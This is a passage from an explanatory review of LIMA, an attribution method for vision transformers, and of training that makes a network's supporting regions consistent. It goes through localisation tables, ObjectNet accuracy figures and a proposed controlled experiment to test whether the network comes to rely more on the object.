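Both of LIMA's shares are less impressive than they look. If the boxes in this test are about as large as those in ImageNet-S, which cover 59% of the picture on average, LIMA's regions on the original networks contain no more of the box than randomly chosen regions would.

### Training a network for consistent evidence

Jiao and colleagues used LIMA mainly to train the networks. Their method is based on the idea that a classifier should use the same part of a motorcycle when the image is flipped. For each suitable image, LIMA finds an ordered list of regions that support the prediction. The method then flips or otherwise transforms the image and trains the network so that a new search would pick the matching regions in the same order.

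At step i of the search, let q(r) be the score after adding region r, and r* the region that should come next. Every rival region r adds a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\; q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta\big)$$

where δ is a margin. If the right region scores 0.50, a rival scores 0.55 and the margin is 0.10, the penalty is 0.15. Another term penalises the network if the complete list of regions doesn't give the class a probability of at least 0.7, plus the margin. The method uses an image only if the network classifies it correctly and confidently and the list covers a small enough area. It needs no object annotations.

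These are the localisation scores before and after this training:

| Score | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after | ViT-L/16 before | ViT-L/16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, regions overlap the box | 0.824 | 0.891 | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| LIMA, share of regions in the box | 0.551 | 0.683 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
| Grad-ECLIP, pointing game | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Grad-ECLIP, share in the box | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.448 | 0.505 |

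LIMA's scores improve on both networks even though its regions shrink, from 55% of the image to 31% on ViT-B/16 and from 57% to 37% on ViT-L/16. Smaller regions would hit the box less often by chance, so the improvement isn't a side effect of their size. (Other tables in the paper give 24% and 37% for what seems to be the same ViT-B/16, but these are also well below 55%.)

Grad-ECLIP was not used in this training, and its scores hardly change on ViT-B/16. They improve on ViT-L/16, but CGC, an older training method that makes gradient-based maps more consistent, improves them slightly more, to 0.563 and 0.506. The training therefore mostly benefits the attribution method that supplied its signal.

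### Does a more focused map mean that the network relies on the object?

A change in localisation score does not necessarily mean that the network's reliance on the object has changed. *How to Probe* shows this with two equivalent classifiers whose scores differ by more than 50 points even though all their predictions are the same, so reliance on the object cannot explain the difference.

Retraining the whole network could change what it relies on, and Jiao and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. In their faithfulness tests, revealing LIMA's regions restored the class score faster after training, and hiding them reduced it faster. But during training the network is given partly blacked-out images and rewarded for recognising the class from the chosen regions. This practice should improve its results on such images whether or not the regions contain the object. The method also takes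 its targets from the network's own choices. If the network recognises motorcycles by the road, the training could teach it to use the road more consistently.

Their accuracy tests on new images are more independent. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the pretrained ViT-B/16 classifies 36.1% of images correctly, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.9% with the new method. Using the object more would help here, but so would better recognition of unusual poses. CGC also reaches 39.1% on ObjectNet, although the regions LIMA finds for it are larger than those for the original network and lie slightly less inside the box, so much of this gain evidently doesn't require focused maps.

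A more direct experiment would fine-tune several copies of one checkpoint on the same images for the same number of steps. Some copies would use only the classification loss, and others would add the penalties. A control group would train on images with random regions blacked out, because training on incomplete images might alone explain the results. Running several random seeds per group would show how much the results vary by chance.

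The experimenter would then move objects into unfamiliar scenes and remove objects from their own scenes, as Bersch and colleagues did to study background use. If the copies with the penalties lose less accuracy than the control group in unfamiliar scenes and are worse at naming missing objects from the background, the training has made them rely more on the object. If their maps become more focused but neither accuracy differs from the control group's, the extra focus reflects a change in the maps more than in what the network uses. The maps should come from a method not used in the training, and each network's settings should be chosen on the same validation images.
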